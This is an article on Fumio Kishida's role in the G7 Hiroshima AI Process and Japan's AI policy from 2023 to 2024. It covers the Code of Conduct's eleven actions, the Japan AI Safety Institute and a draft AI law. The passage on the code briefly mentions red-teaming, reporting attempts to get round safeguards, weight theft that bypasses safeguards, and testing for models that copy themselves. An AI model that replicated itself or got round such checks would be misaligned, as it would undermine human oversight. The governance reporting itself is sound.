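# Fumio Kishida and the G7 Hiroshima AI Process

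## Kishida and the launch of the process, to May 2023

The Hiroshima AI Process is an effort by the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, to develop common rules for generative AI and other advanced AI systems. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Fumio Kishida, then Prime Minister of Japan, chaired the G7 in 2023 and gave the process its name. The G7 leaders ordered the work at their summit in Hiroshima that May, and by the autumn their governments had agreed on a voluntary Code of Conduct for companies that develop advanced AI systems.

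Kishida entered parliament in 1993 for a constituency in Hiroshima. He was foreign minister from 2012 to 2017, the longest continuous tenure in post-war Japan, and prime minister from October 2021 to October 2024. His lifelong public cause was nuclear disarmament. At the close of the 2023 G7 summit, he recalled hosting the group's foreign ministers in Hiroshima in the spring of 2016, a month before Barack Obama visited the city (Kishida, 2023, *Press Conference by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio as Chair of the G7*). Days before the 2023 summit, he was still presenting it in terms of disarmament, promising a strong message for a world free of nuclear weapons (The Japan Times, 2023).

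### What a G7 chair can do

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. The group has no founding treaty and no power to make law. A different member chairs it each year, and the chair hosts the summit, proposes the agenda, invites guests and convenes the ministers who prepare for the summit. Shikata (2023), in *Japan’s priority policies and perspectives for G7 Hiroshima Summit*, a government briefing, counted 15 ministerial meetings in different Japanese cities that year. The chair can propose a subject and press for a result by a certain date, but everyone must agree to the wording.

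The Hiroshima process produces soft law, meaning guidance that governments or international bodies issue without legal force or penalties. Countries with very different legal systems can agree to it quickly, and nobody can sue a company for ignoring it. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that states keep the decisive say over such commitments, from setting the agenda to implementation, even when companies and civil society take part in the talks. That seems right for the agenda and negotiation of the Hiroshima process, but less so for its implementation, since companies would have to carry out most of what the governments agreed.

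### What Japan brought to the subject

Japan had used its previous turn as G7 chair, in 2016, to start a discussion of AI principles within the group. The G7 digital ministers (2023) later credited that discussion with helping lead to the AI principles adopted in 2019 by the OECD, a body of mostly wealthy democracies. In November 2022 Japan also became chair of the Global Partnership on AI, which was launched in 2020 with G7 support and runs practical AI projects, so it chaired both groups for most of 2023.

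Japan's second contribution was an agenda on data called "Data Free Flow with Trust", the idea that data should cross borders freely under agreed safeguards for privacy, security and intellectual property. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe introduced the phrase in January 2019, and the leaders of the G20, a wider group of large economies, took it up at Osaka that June. A British roadmap followed in 2021 and a German action plan in 2022, but in April 2023 the G7 ministers still saw a need for "tangible progress". They agreed to create a standing body, the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership, in which governments and outside experts would work on the practical obstacles. The G7 leaders endorsed it in Hiroshima.

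Kishida himself tied this agenda to AI. According to the summit file in the Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), he told the other leaders that putting the data idea into practice would help build trustworthy, human-centred AI, and he promised that Japan would contribute to the new body. Sanae Takaichi, prime minister in 2026, also linked the two at that year's G7 summit in Evian, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan.

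The copyright law Kishida inherited was more contentious. Training an AI model involves copying large numbers of works, which ordinarily requires the owners' permission. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act removes that requirement in many cases. It lets anyone use a work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary" so long as the purpose is not to "enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in that work", and it gives data analysis as an example. The rationale is that extracting statistics from a million novels, unlike reading one, does not take what copyright protects.

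Japan passed the first version of this exception in 2009, before any other country, and broadened it in 2018. In *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan* (2024), Tatsuhiro Ueno, a law professor at Waseda University, considers it more robust than its foreign counterparts because it covers both commercial and non-commercial users, copyright owners cannot opt out, and the user need not have obtained the work lawfully. Ueno is not a neutral observer, as he has promoted Japan as a "paradise" for machine learning for years.

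The article does not apply where the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", but creators and publishers doubted that this limit was enough. According to the Japan Patent Attorneys Association's *Copyright infringement by AI products Eligibility of AI products as works* (2025), the newspaper publishers' association and other organisations warned that AI could produce content in bulk while the owners of the training material earned nothing from it, until creators could no longer afford to work. They also feared a spread of outputs that draw heavily on the originals.

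The government answered with guidance and left the law as it was. An expert subcommittee under the Agency for Cultural Affairs met seven times between July 2023 and February 2024, received 24,938 public comments, and published its "General Understanding on AI and Copyright" on 15 March 2024. The aim, according to the Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*, was to settle worries without waiting for court rulings to accumulate. On Ueno's account, the subcommittee narrowed the exception in a few places:

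- The exception falls away if the developer also has an "enjoyment" purpose, for instance if someone trains an existing model further so that it reproduces the original expression of the works.
- Lookalike outputs alone do not prove such a purpose. "Remarkably" frequent ones may count as evidence of it, and the adverb went in after Ueno objected to an earlier draft.
- A developer may infringe by getting round technical blocks to copy a website in bulk, if the owner evidently plans to sell that material as a database for analysis.

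The members could not agree about training a model on a single creator's work, as when a company trains a model only on one artist's pictures and the model then floods the market with new pictures in that artist's style. Most members held that copyright does not protect style, so the artist has lost nothing that the law recognises. A minority thought that lost demand could itself be unreasonable prejudice, and after repeated redrafting the main text included both views. The guidance leaves open what is probably the most important question for illustrators.

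### March and April 2023

In March 2023, the opposition lawmaker Kazuma Nakatani used ChatGPT to write a question for Kishida in parliament and to predict his answer. Nakatani told Kishida that ChatGPT's answer was more sincere than his. Kishida replied that his own answer was more specific, and acknowledged that AI could help officials use more information.

At about the same time, a project team of Kishida's governing Liberal Democratic Party was preparing a white paper on AI, and had a draft ready on 30 March. The draft *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023) described large general-purpose models as a possible trigger for new economic growth. Most of its proposals concerned computing power, Japanese-language data and the use of AI in government. It also noted that Japan placed 29th of 63 countries in a ranking of digital competitiveness.

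The Liberal Democratic Party stopped short of calling for an AI law in its 2023 white paper. The English summary, *The AI White Paper* (2023), notes that Japan had no binding rules aimed at AI. The party's team wanted the government to study what the EU, the United States and China were planning, and then to consider "concretely" whether legislation was necessary against grave violations of human rights, threats to national security and interference in the democratic process. It also urged the government to use the G7 chair to shape international rules. In 2024, a party team went further and drafted a law.

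On 10 April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Kishida in Tokyo. The chief cabinet secretary, Hirokazu Matsuno, said the two had discussed the technology's merits and its risks, including those to privacy and copyright, according to Arab News' *OpenAI CEO considers opening office as Japan govt eyes adoption* (2023). The Taipei Times reported that they also discussed how to mitigate the technology's downsides. Matsuno said Japan would consider using ChatGPT in government if it could resolve the concerns about privacy and cybersecurity. Italy had temporarily banned the chatbot days earlier. Altman told reporters that he was thinking of opening an office in Japan, which OpenAI did in April 2024, and wanted to make its models better at Japanese. At the governing party's headquarters he said he hoped Japan would play a part in rule-making.

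Seiji Kihara, Kishida's deputy chief cabinet secretary, attended the meeting. In *せいじ便り 94号*, a newsletter to his supporters, Kihara (2023) wrote that the government had thought it important to hear from a developer directly, and that Kishida was the first G7 leader to do so.

Nine days later Kishida told executives of regional newspapers that the G7 leaders would discuss ChatGPT in Hiroshima. "International rules need to be created," he said, according to Reuters' *Japan’s Kishida says ChatGPT will be on G7 summit agenda* (2023). On 24 April a new team of officials from across the ministries met for 25 minutes under Hideki Murai, an adviser to Kishida. Preparation for the G7 was already on the agenda, according to the minutes in the Cabinet Office's *第１回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023).

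The G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki, north-west of Tokyo, on 29 and 30 April. Their main difficulty was that the EU was writing a binding AI law while Japan had none in preparation. They agreed that members shared the goal of trustworthy AI, but that the approaches and policy instruments for reaching it "may vary across G7 members". They aimed for interoperability rather than common rules, so that a company complying with one country's framework should find it easier to comply with another's.

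The G7 ministers also planned further talks on generative AI, covering governance, intellectual property including copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. They had therefore set out the substance of the Hiroshima mandate almost three weeks before the summit, though it did not yet have a name or a deadline.

### The voice clone and the AI Strategy Council

On 9 May Kishida invited six people in their thirties and forties who worked on AI to his office. One of them, the engineer Takahiro Anno, surprised him by speaking in Kishida's own voice, using a program that had needed two hours of training (Sim, *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima*, 2023). Another guest, Fumiko Kudo, asked for international rules. Kishida used the meeting to announce an AI council of experts and officials, and said that a big question was whether the government could keep pace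 with the field (Jiji Press, *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で*, 2023).

The AI Strategy Council met two days later, for 40 minutes. Its chairman was Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, and the seven other members included a lawyer, the head of Sony's research company and the president of a cloud provider. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), record their remarks without names and show that they disagreed about regulation. One called the choice between regulating and not regulating unproductive, and said sensible binding rules against grave risks could make business more predictable. Another wanted to rely on soft law as far as possible. One participant doubted that Japan could write good safety standards without large models of its own, and argued that rules based on watching a black box from outside might only hold the technology back.

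One member put Japan's trade deficit in information services at 4.7 trillion yen and cited a forecast that the deficit in cloud services alone would reach nearly 10 trillion by 2030. On those figures, Japan became poorer as it digitised with foreign products. Another member spoke about fabricated images of a flood in Shizuoka that had spread on social media the year before.

Kishida closed the session by saying that no country was choosing pure promotion or pure regulation, and that the G7 chair had to lead on common understanding and rules. He asked for the council's conclusions to be used in both domestic policy and the international work.

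The first such conclusions came on 26 May, just after the summit, in the AI Strategic Council's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*. The council listed seven concerns: leaks of confidential and personal information, easier crime, disinformation, more sophisticated cyberattacks, the handling of AI in schools, copyright infringement and unemployment. It wanted "guardrails", starting with developers and users assessing the risks themselves. The government should then apply existing law where it fits, and consider new measures only where existing law might fail, taking into account what other countries were doing. The council used the phrase "most important" only for the supply of computing power and data.

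### What the leaders ordered

Kishida first spoke publicly of a "Hiroshima AI Process" on 15 May, four days before the summit opened. The leaders discussed it over a working lunch on the first day. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, they agreed that generative AI needed governance in line with G7 values, and that ministers should promptly discuss it under the Hiroshima name and report within the year.

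In the communiqué of 20 May the leaders told their ministers to establish the process through a G7 working group, "in an inclusive manner", together with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. The discussions "could include" the same topics as at Takasaki. The list did not include loss of control over AI or catastrophic misuse, and the leaders did not ask for a code of conduct or any other specific product. The deadline was also loose. The English text refers to "discussions on generative AI by the end of this year", while the Japanese government's provisional translation tells ministers to set up the process by then. Only the lunch summary clearly calls for results.

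The leaders kept the clause about varying approaches but made two changes near it. The ministers had wanted technical standards to come from "private sector-led" bodies; the leaders dropped those words and added that work on AI standards should be "respectful of legally binding frameworks". Both changes suit the EU, whose parliament had taken a first step towards its AI law that month, but there is no record of who asked for them. Regulation also had support outside Europe. Altman had told the US Senate in the same week that government intervention would be "critical", according to RTÉ's *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI*.

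### Why Kishida took it up

The best-documented reason is that Kishida chaired the G7. He said repeatedly that spring that the chair had to lead on a problem that crosses borders, and Kihara gave supporters the same explanation. The hope of industrial gain is nearly as well documented, in the party's white paper and the council's papers, but it explains Japan's domestic policy better than it explains an international process.

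It is harder to date when disinformation became a motive. A year later, in a speech at the OECD (*ＯＥＣＤ閣僚理事会サイドイベント*), Kishida (2024) called it the dark side of generative AI and said, in retrospect, that he had launched the process to reduce such risks while keeping the opportunities. Sim connects his remarks at the first council with deepfakes, but the official minutes record him mentioning only "potential and risks". The voice clone may have made an impression on him, but it cannot have been the origin of the idea, since he had called for international rules three weeks before he heard it.

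Other explanations of Kishida's motives are guesswork. An unnamed government source told the Asahi Shimbun that Japan was a tortoise overtaking the hares while regulation made them rest, which suggests an interest in keeping international rules light, but the source was describing Japan's position, not Kishida's motives. *進む科学者集団の AI活用議論 政治家と科学者の対話・共創も* (2023), from the science news site 客観日本, described Japan as reputedly a lap behind in generative AI, and one council member complained of the country's thin presence at international forums. Japan may therefore have seen rule-making as a way to gain influence. In his opening statement to the press at the end of the summit, Kishida spoke at length about nuclear weapons but did not mention AI, so he did not draw there the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb that the process's name might suggest.

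## The principles and the code of conduct, June to December 2023

G7 governments ranked disinformation as the greatest risk of generative AI in a 2023 OECD questionnaire. The G7 leaders had called for an early stocktaking of the technology, so the OECD asked members about its opportunities and risks and compiled their answers in July and August. It published the results in September as *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which it called a "snapshot in time" of the first half of the year. Canada's privacy commissioner later told parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the next highest risks were copyright, privacy, and bias and discrimination, in that order.

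The G7 (2023) digital ministers welcomed the report on 7 September and noted that it had also identified transparency, fairness, security and safety as shared concerns. The opportunities it identified included higher productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship, better healthcare and help with the climate crisis. The respondents were governments, so their answers show what worried ministries in early 2023, not how likely the harms were. The ministers' summary did not mention weapons or models that copy themselves, though the Code of Conduct covered both less than two months later.

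The ministers promised to write principles and a code of conduct for developers first, because they considered those the most urgent, and to finish principles for everyone else by the end of the year. They also published ten draft principles for developers.

### Kishida in Kyoto

Kishida spent part of his August holiday at a lecture on generative AI at the University of Tokyo, according to *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (2023), a Yomiuri Shimbun article carried by Asia News Network. An aide told the newspaper that Kishida thought a "guard rail" against the risks was necessary.

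Kishida set out his views at more length on 9 October in Kyoto, where Japan was hosting the Internet Governance Forum, a UN conference on how the internet is run. In his keynote to a session on AI, published by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan as *Internet Governance Forum 2023* (2023), he noted that people had compared generative AI with the internet, and said AI was "about to change human history". He hoped it would bring new drugs and medical treatments and make work more efficient. He also promised an economic package by the end of the month, with support for computing power, Japanese foundation models and the use of AI by smaller companies.

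He warned of "sophisticated fake images and disinformation that cause social disruption" and suggested countering them with tools that can prove who a piece of information came from. The Yomiuri article mentions one such tool, Originator Profile, which lets readers check whether online material is authentic. He kept to the middle position on regulation he had taken in May, and called for "the wisdom of mankind" to balance regulation against promotion. He wanted international rules that would also benefit countries outside the G7, including the Global South.

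The other speakers included executives of Meta and Google and officials from Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore. They supported the Hiroshima process, but some wanted more countries and companies to take part, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 High Level Session V on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Participants worried that a few countries and companies were building all the large language models, and saw open-source models as a way to spread the technology. They suggested that the code clarify who is responsible for what and address the trade-off between security and openness. The G7 published the code three weeks later, without taking a position on whether developers should release their models openly.

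### The eleven actions

On 30 October the leaders welcomed the Guiding Principles and the code of conduct, both for developers, in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). The two documents share the same eleven headings. The eight-page *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* adds what developers should do under each heading.

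The governments had changed the September draft in several places. They added the eleventh heading, on training data, personal data and intellectual property. They extended safety measures from "prior to deployment" to a system's whole life, and asked developers to report incidents as well as share information. They also softened some of the text. Developers were now to use watermarking only "where technically feasible", and to adopt international technical standards "where appropriate" instead of aligning with recognised ones.

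Actions 1 and 2 concern testing and monitoring. Before release, developers should have their own staff and independent outsiders test a system in secure environments at several checkpoints. The methods include red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Developers should also keep records of their datasets and decisions so that others can trace what went wrong. After release, they should watch for misuse and new vulnerabilities, and could pay outsiders who report them.

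Actions 3 to 5 concern disclosure. Developers should publish a transparency report for "all new significant releases", with details of safety evaluations, the system's limits and red-teaming results. They should tell other developers and, "as appropriate", public authorities about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. They should also publish their policies for governing AI and managing its risks.

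Under Action 6, developers should protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The code therefore includes limits on staff access to the weights and a programme for detecting insiders who might leak or steal them.

Action 7, on marking AI-generated content, comes closest to what Kishida had proposed in Kyoto. He had spoken of proving who made a piece of information, whereas under the code developers mark what their own systems produce, with an identifier for the service or model but not necessarily for the user. Such a watermark can expose a fake made with a cooperating company's product, but it cannot confirm that a news report is genuine, and fakes made with other software carry no mark.

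The last four actions are more general. Developers should prioritize research on reducing risks (Action 8), apply AI to areas such as climate change, health and education (Action 9), help to develop technical standards (Action 10), and look after the quality and legality of their data (Action 11). Unlike the others, Action 9 has little to do with safety. It reflects the governments' wish to encourage the industry as well as restrain it.

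### The risks and where they came from

The most specific passage in the code is under Action 1, where developers "commit to devote attention" to seven kinds of risk "as appropriate":

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which AI could make easier to obtain, "including for non-state actors".
- Offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in software.
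- Dangers to health and safety, including "the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure".
- Models that make copies of themselves or train other models.
- Bias, discrimination and violations of the law, including privacy law.
- Threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation.
- A single event that sets off a chain reaction, with serious harm to as much as a whole city, community or field of activity.

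Much of this list came from the United States. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test for biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, control of physical systems, self-replication, and bias. The code follows their wording closely in places, including a remark that offensive cyber capabilities can also be useful for defence. The G7 added risks involving nuclear weapons, critical infrastructure, models that train other models, democratic values and the chain reaction. Actions 5, 10 and 11, on governance policies, standards and data, also had no counterpart in the American commitments.

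No company had signed the code, whereas the White House's text had named companies behind it. This probably explains the code's odd use of "commit to". The American companies could write that they "commit" to something because they were making the promises. In the code, governments wrote that organisations "commit to" paying attention to the listed risks, working with others to reduce them and investing in research, although no organisation had yet made these commitments.

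The code uses "should" for most other actions, such as transparency reports and the protection of weights. It uses the even weaker "are encouraged to" for rewards to people who report vulnerabilities, labels that tell users they are dealing with an AI system, and the quality of training data. Developers are also "encouraged to implement appropriate safeguards" for intellectual property, and should comply with the law that applies to them. For a developer training a model in Japan, that law included the broad exception in Article 30-4, so Japanese publishers and illustrators got very little from the code.

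None of these verbs creates a legal duty. They matter mainly to a company that wants to say it follows the code, because it can still say so if it skips what the governments only encourage. Even the firmest passage is vague. Organisations "should not" develop or deploy systems that facilitate terrorism or pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but the governments did not define "substantial" or say who would decide which risks qualify.

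The code has no penalties, and each jurisdiction may implement it in its own way. The governments presented it as guidance for use while they "develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules. But they promised to propose monitoring tools, and this led to the 2025 Reporting Framework.

Yutaka Matsuo, the chairman of Kishida's AI Strategy Council, defended the result in an article by the Government of Japan. According to the article, the wording is somewhat abstract so that people with different views could agree to it. Matsuo considered it "a great achievement" to have included some specifics, and thought speed was essential because the technology was moving fast. As a government adviser he had reason to praise the agreement, but the list of risks supports his view. In May the leaders had ordered discussions that "could include" copyright and disinformation, and by October they had agreed that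 developers should test whether their models can replicate themselves.

### Bletchley and the fake Kishida

Two days after the leaders' statement, Britain opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, a meeting on the risks of the most advanced AI. Kishida joined online from his office in Tokyo on the second day, 2 November, according to *AI Safety Summit* (2023) by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. At the leaders' session, he presented the Hiroshima process and the new G7 statement. The Cabinet Office listed this as part of Japan's outreach. According to the Government of Japan's paraphrase, he said he wanted to work closely with efforts like the British one on rules that would benefit the whole international community.

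On the same day, someone posted a 30-second video on X in which Kishida appeared to make vulgar sexual remarks on live television. It drew 2.32 million views within a day, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *AI-Generated Fake Video of Kishida, Japanese PM, Spreading*. The clip came from a nearly four-minute version that had been on the Japanese video site Niconico since the summer.

A 25-year-old man from Osaka admitted to the Yomiuri Shimbun that he had made the video. According to the newspaper's account in the Borneo Bulletin, he trained an AI program on recordings of Kishida's news conferences and of a speech to his party, then spoke the lines himself and used the program to change his voice into Kishida's. He took the picture from a news report on an online press conference, altered the mouth movements to match, and added a "breaking news" caption in a typeface like that of Nippon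 Television, whose logo was also on the screen. This took him about an hour. He described the video as satire, and The Japan Times (2023) reported that he called it a "little joke". Nippon Television called the misuse of its content and logo "unforgivable".

The video was a good example of the danger Kishida had described in Kyoto, but the code would probably not have prevented it. The code addresses organisations that develop the most advanced systems, and a hobbyist can imitate a voice with much simpler software. It also places no duties on the sites where fakes spread. Kazutoshi Sasahara, an expert on AI-generated fake videos at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, told the Yomiuri that the first step was for websites and platforms to take countermeasures. A tool like Originator Profile might have helped, but only if viewers had used it to check whether the clip came from Nippon Television.

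### What December added

The G7's digital ministers met by video on the evening of 1 December and agreed on the Comprehensive Policy Framework. *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers’ Meeting* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists the framework's four parts: the OECD's stocktaking report, the Guiding Principles, the Code of Conduct and joint projects. The leaders endorsed the framework on 6 December in their *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders Statement* (2023), most of which concerns Ukraine, the Middle East, China and the economy.

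On 30 October the leaders welcomed only the code and the principles for developers, though some accounts date the whole framework to that day. The leaders told their ministers to complete the framework by the end of the year.

The main new text was a set of Guiding Principles for all AI actors, meaning everyone from developers to the companies and individuals who use their systems. The G7 (2023) ministers applied the eleven existing principles to this wider group "when and as relevant and appropriate", and acknowledged that some made sense only for developers. For example, a company that uses a chatbot for customer service can report a fault but cannot secure the model's weights, because it does not have them.

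The ministers then added a twelfth principle, under which AI actors should improve their own and, where appropriate, other people's understanding of AI, including how it can worsen disinformation, and should share information about new risks. The principle also covers developers, but it is the one most clearly written for users. The ministers also specified that users of open-source systems are "not exempt", which partly answered the Kyoto discussion but addressed only users, not developers.

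The joint projects were more modest. The ministers backed a Global Challenge, run by the OECD, UNESCO and other partners, to find and test ideas for building trust and countering disinformation. They also expected projects from a new centre of the Global Partnership on AI in Tokyo. A work plan for 2024, when Italy would take over the chair, included winning support from other governments, developing the promised monitoring tools, and setting up a website listing organisations that commit to the code.

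Ministers and leaders both described the result as "the first successful international framework" with guiding principles and a code of conduct. The claim to be first is defensible only with that qualification, because the OECD had issued international AI principles in 2019 and UNESCO had issued a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The G7 added detailed guidance for the companies building the largest models.

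### The code beside the EU's AI Act

EU negotiators reached a political agreement on their AI Act within days of the leaders' endorsement. The Act is binding law. It bans some uses of AI and puts most of its requirements on high-risk uses, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) explain in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Its rules for "general-purpose" models cover roughly the same technology as the Hiroshima code.

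The code applies to "the most advanced" systems but gives no test for deciding which systems qualify. The Act covers any general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever its developer is based, and adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

The duties in the EU's AI Act overlap a good deal with the code of conduct. All providers of general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source ones, must keep technical documentation. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or attack. The Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content only as far as is technically feasible, and the code has the same qualification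 on watermarking. The code is broader in some respects, since it includes work on climate change and education, which the Act does not require.

The main difference is enforcement. The European Commission can demand information from a provider, evaluate its model and fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company that does not comply with the Hiroshima code faces embarrassment at worst.

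The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their providers followed in August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which have a separate timetable.

### Does compatibility prove anything?

Hiroki Habuka of Kyoto University and David Socol de la Osa of Hitotsubashi University see the overlap as the code's main strength. They compared the code with AI regulation across the G7 and found a "high degree of interoperability". Canada and the EU had chosen broad laws, while Japan, Britain and the United States leaned towards rules for particular industries or for powerful models. But all of them concentrated on high-risk AI and had common principles, such as transparency and the prevention of bias. They think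 the code can serve as a common reference for the interoperability the G7 ministers had sought at Takasaki, and that governments can build on it without first agreeing on a treaty.

The obvious objection is that a text compatible with every regime requires little change to any of them. G7 members had to agree unanimously, and each would have resisted wording that required a change in its own law, so the code would probably fit national policies closely even if it had no effect. Habuka and Socol de la Osa acknowledge that soft law does not guarantee compliance. Their proposed improvements, including a common vocabulary, firmer risk management and ways for people harmed by AI to seek redress, also indicate what the code lacks. *AI for Good*, a report by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, similarly notes that the code's flexibility leaves room for innovation but "relies heavily on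 the willingness of companies and governments".

The objection is right about governments. No G7 member had to pass, repeal or amend a law because of the code, and Japan could sign it without changing its copyright exception. The objection is less convincing about companies. Independent testing before release, a public report on every significant model and tight control of the weights all cost money and can delay a product, and in October 2023 no law in Japan required a developer to do any of them. But the governments had not yet given outsiders a way to tell which companies took the code seriously.

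## Japan's policy at home and abroad in Kishida's last year, 2024

### The Japan AI Safety Institute

On 21 December 2023, Kishida told his AI Strategy Council that Japan would set up an AI safety institute, saying the country needed an organisation to study how to evaluate AI safety and to write standards (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2024). Britain and the United States had announced similar institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* reported that the Japanese institute might also accredit AI companies, which would have given outsiders a way to identify careful developers.

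The institute, Japan AISI for short, opened on 14 February 2024 without that role. It is not a separate legal entity. Ten ministries and agencies founded it with five public bodies, one of which, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, houses its secretariat. Its secretary general, Hiramoto (2025), called it a "virtual organization" in *Data related activities in AISI and IPA*. A council of ministries in the Cabinet Office sets its policy, and the institute carries out studies on the ministries' instructions.

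The Japan AI Safety Institute had about 30 people in January 2025, including part-timers, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025). They worked in five teams, on strategy, frameworks, technology, security and standards. The first director, Akiko Murakami, was also chief digital officer of the insurer Sompo Japan.

The Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI) cannot compel developers to do anything. In March 2024, the Cabinet Office compared it with its US and British counterparts. In the United States, President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of certain models to report their safety test results to the government. The British institute tested models itself but relied on developers for access. The Japanese institute was to study standards and test methods and cooperate with the other two. Its June presentation, *AI Safety Institute (AISI)*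 (2024), describes it as "not an R&D organization".

In 2024 the Japan AI Safety Institute mainly produced documents. It matched the terms of Japan's business guidelines with those of the American government's risk management framework, so that a company using one could follow the other. In September it published a guide to what a safety evaluation should cover and another on red-teaming. The Hiroshima code calls on developers to test their systems but gives little detail on how, and the two guides partly filled that gap.

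The institute also had a very wide remit for its size. Its definition of AI safety includes fairness, privacy, security and transparency, and the Cabinet Office provisionally planned not to limit it to generative AI or large models. The same 30 people could have to advise on data quality, election disinformation and international certification standards. In its status report, the institute acknowledges that its structure is "multi-layered", that its member bodies have different rules for handling information, and that restrictions on civil servants' terms of employment make it harder to recruit experts.

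The government later accepted that the institute was too small. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reports that a draft plan of December 2025 called for doubling the staff "immediately". JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* reports a further ambition to reach about 200 staff, the size of the British institute.

### The AI Guidelines for Business

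The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) brought the Hiroshima principles into Japanese policy on 19 April 2024, when it published the AI Guidelines for Business jointly with the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). The guidelines replaced three documents from before ChatGPT, which METI lists in its notice *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024). These were MIC's 2017 guidelines on AI research and development, its 2019 guidelines on the use of AI, and METI's guidelines on AI governance, most recently issued in 2022.

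Chizuru Suga, the METI official in charge, said at a round table published by the Japan Economic Foundation that the two ministries put more than 100 experts on one mailing list and discussed the text with them as they drafted it, during the Hiroshima negotiations. The public then submitted 3,947 comments on the draft, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Result of Solicitation for Opinions on the “(Draft) AI Guidelines for Business”* (2024).

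The guidelines divide businesses by what they do with AI:

- An AI developer builds or researches AI systems.
- An AI provider puts AI into an application, product or business process and supplies it to others.
- An AI business user uses an AI system or service in its work.

Suppose one company trains a language model, a second builds it into software that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys the software. The first company can examine the training data, the second can test whether the rankings are fair, and only the employer can make sure a person reads the applications before rejecting anyone. A company can have more than one of these roles. The guidelines do not address private individuals because they have none of these roles.

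Ten principles, including safety, fairness, privacy and transparency, apply to all three roles. They build on the OECD's principles and an earlier Japanese set. Businesses that deal with advanced AI systems should also follow the Hiroshima principles as far as they are relevant to their role, and developers of these systems should follow the Code of Conduct as well. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible* (2024), a law firm's newsletter, found the extra requirements in the draft guidelines "basically in line with the Hiroshima AI process".

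This made the code part of Japanese policy but did not make it binding, because the guidelines are voluntary too. Their advantage is that ministries can change them quickly, and they were revised first in November 2024 and again in March 2025 (Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, 2025). The ministries call this approach "agile governance", meaning that government and companies keep reassessing the technology and adjust their rules as they learn. The financial industry also wrote its own AI guidelines, which Japan AISI cites as a sign that the ministries' guidelines were useful.

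Murakami preferred this to legislation. At the same round table, on 4 April 2024, she said that, in her personal opinion, inflexible rules suit AI poorly because of the delay between passing a law and enforcing it. She said the ideal was guidelines that the government updates as the technology changes. Some members of Kishida's party had already concluded that guidelines would not be enough.

### The draft law

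A 2021 METI report called binding rules for AI in general "unnecessary at the moment". In February 2024 the Liberal Democratic Party was preparing to ask for a law within the year, with penalties for foundation model developers such as OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Japan’s ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*. The lawmaker Masaki Taira led the party's AI project team, and volunteers from the team published a working draft that month. The draft was their own proposal, not a government bill.

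The draft "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI" covered only foundation models above a certain scale and with certain purposes. The drafters did not intend it for small models or start-ups. Developers of the covered models would have had to:

- test their models for safety in especially risky areas, using both their own staff and outsiders;
- share information about risks with the government and other companies;
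- invest in cybersecurity to protect unpublished model weights;
- have third parties look for vulnerabilities and report them;
- tell users when they are dealing with generative AI;
- disclose what their models can and cannot do;
- promote research on the risks of AI to society.

These duties match seven of the eight promises that American companies made to the White House in July 2023. The draft omitted the eighth, to develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges. The Hiroshima code drew on the same promises and has a counterpart to each of the seven. The draft would therefore have made much of the code law for the largest developers, while the code's provisions on training data, copyright and technical standards would have remained voluntary.

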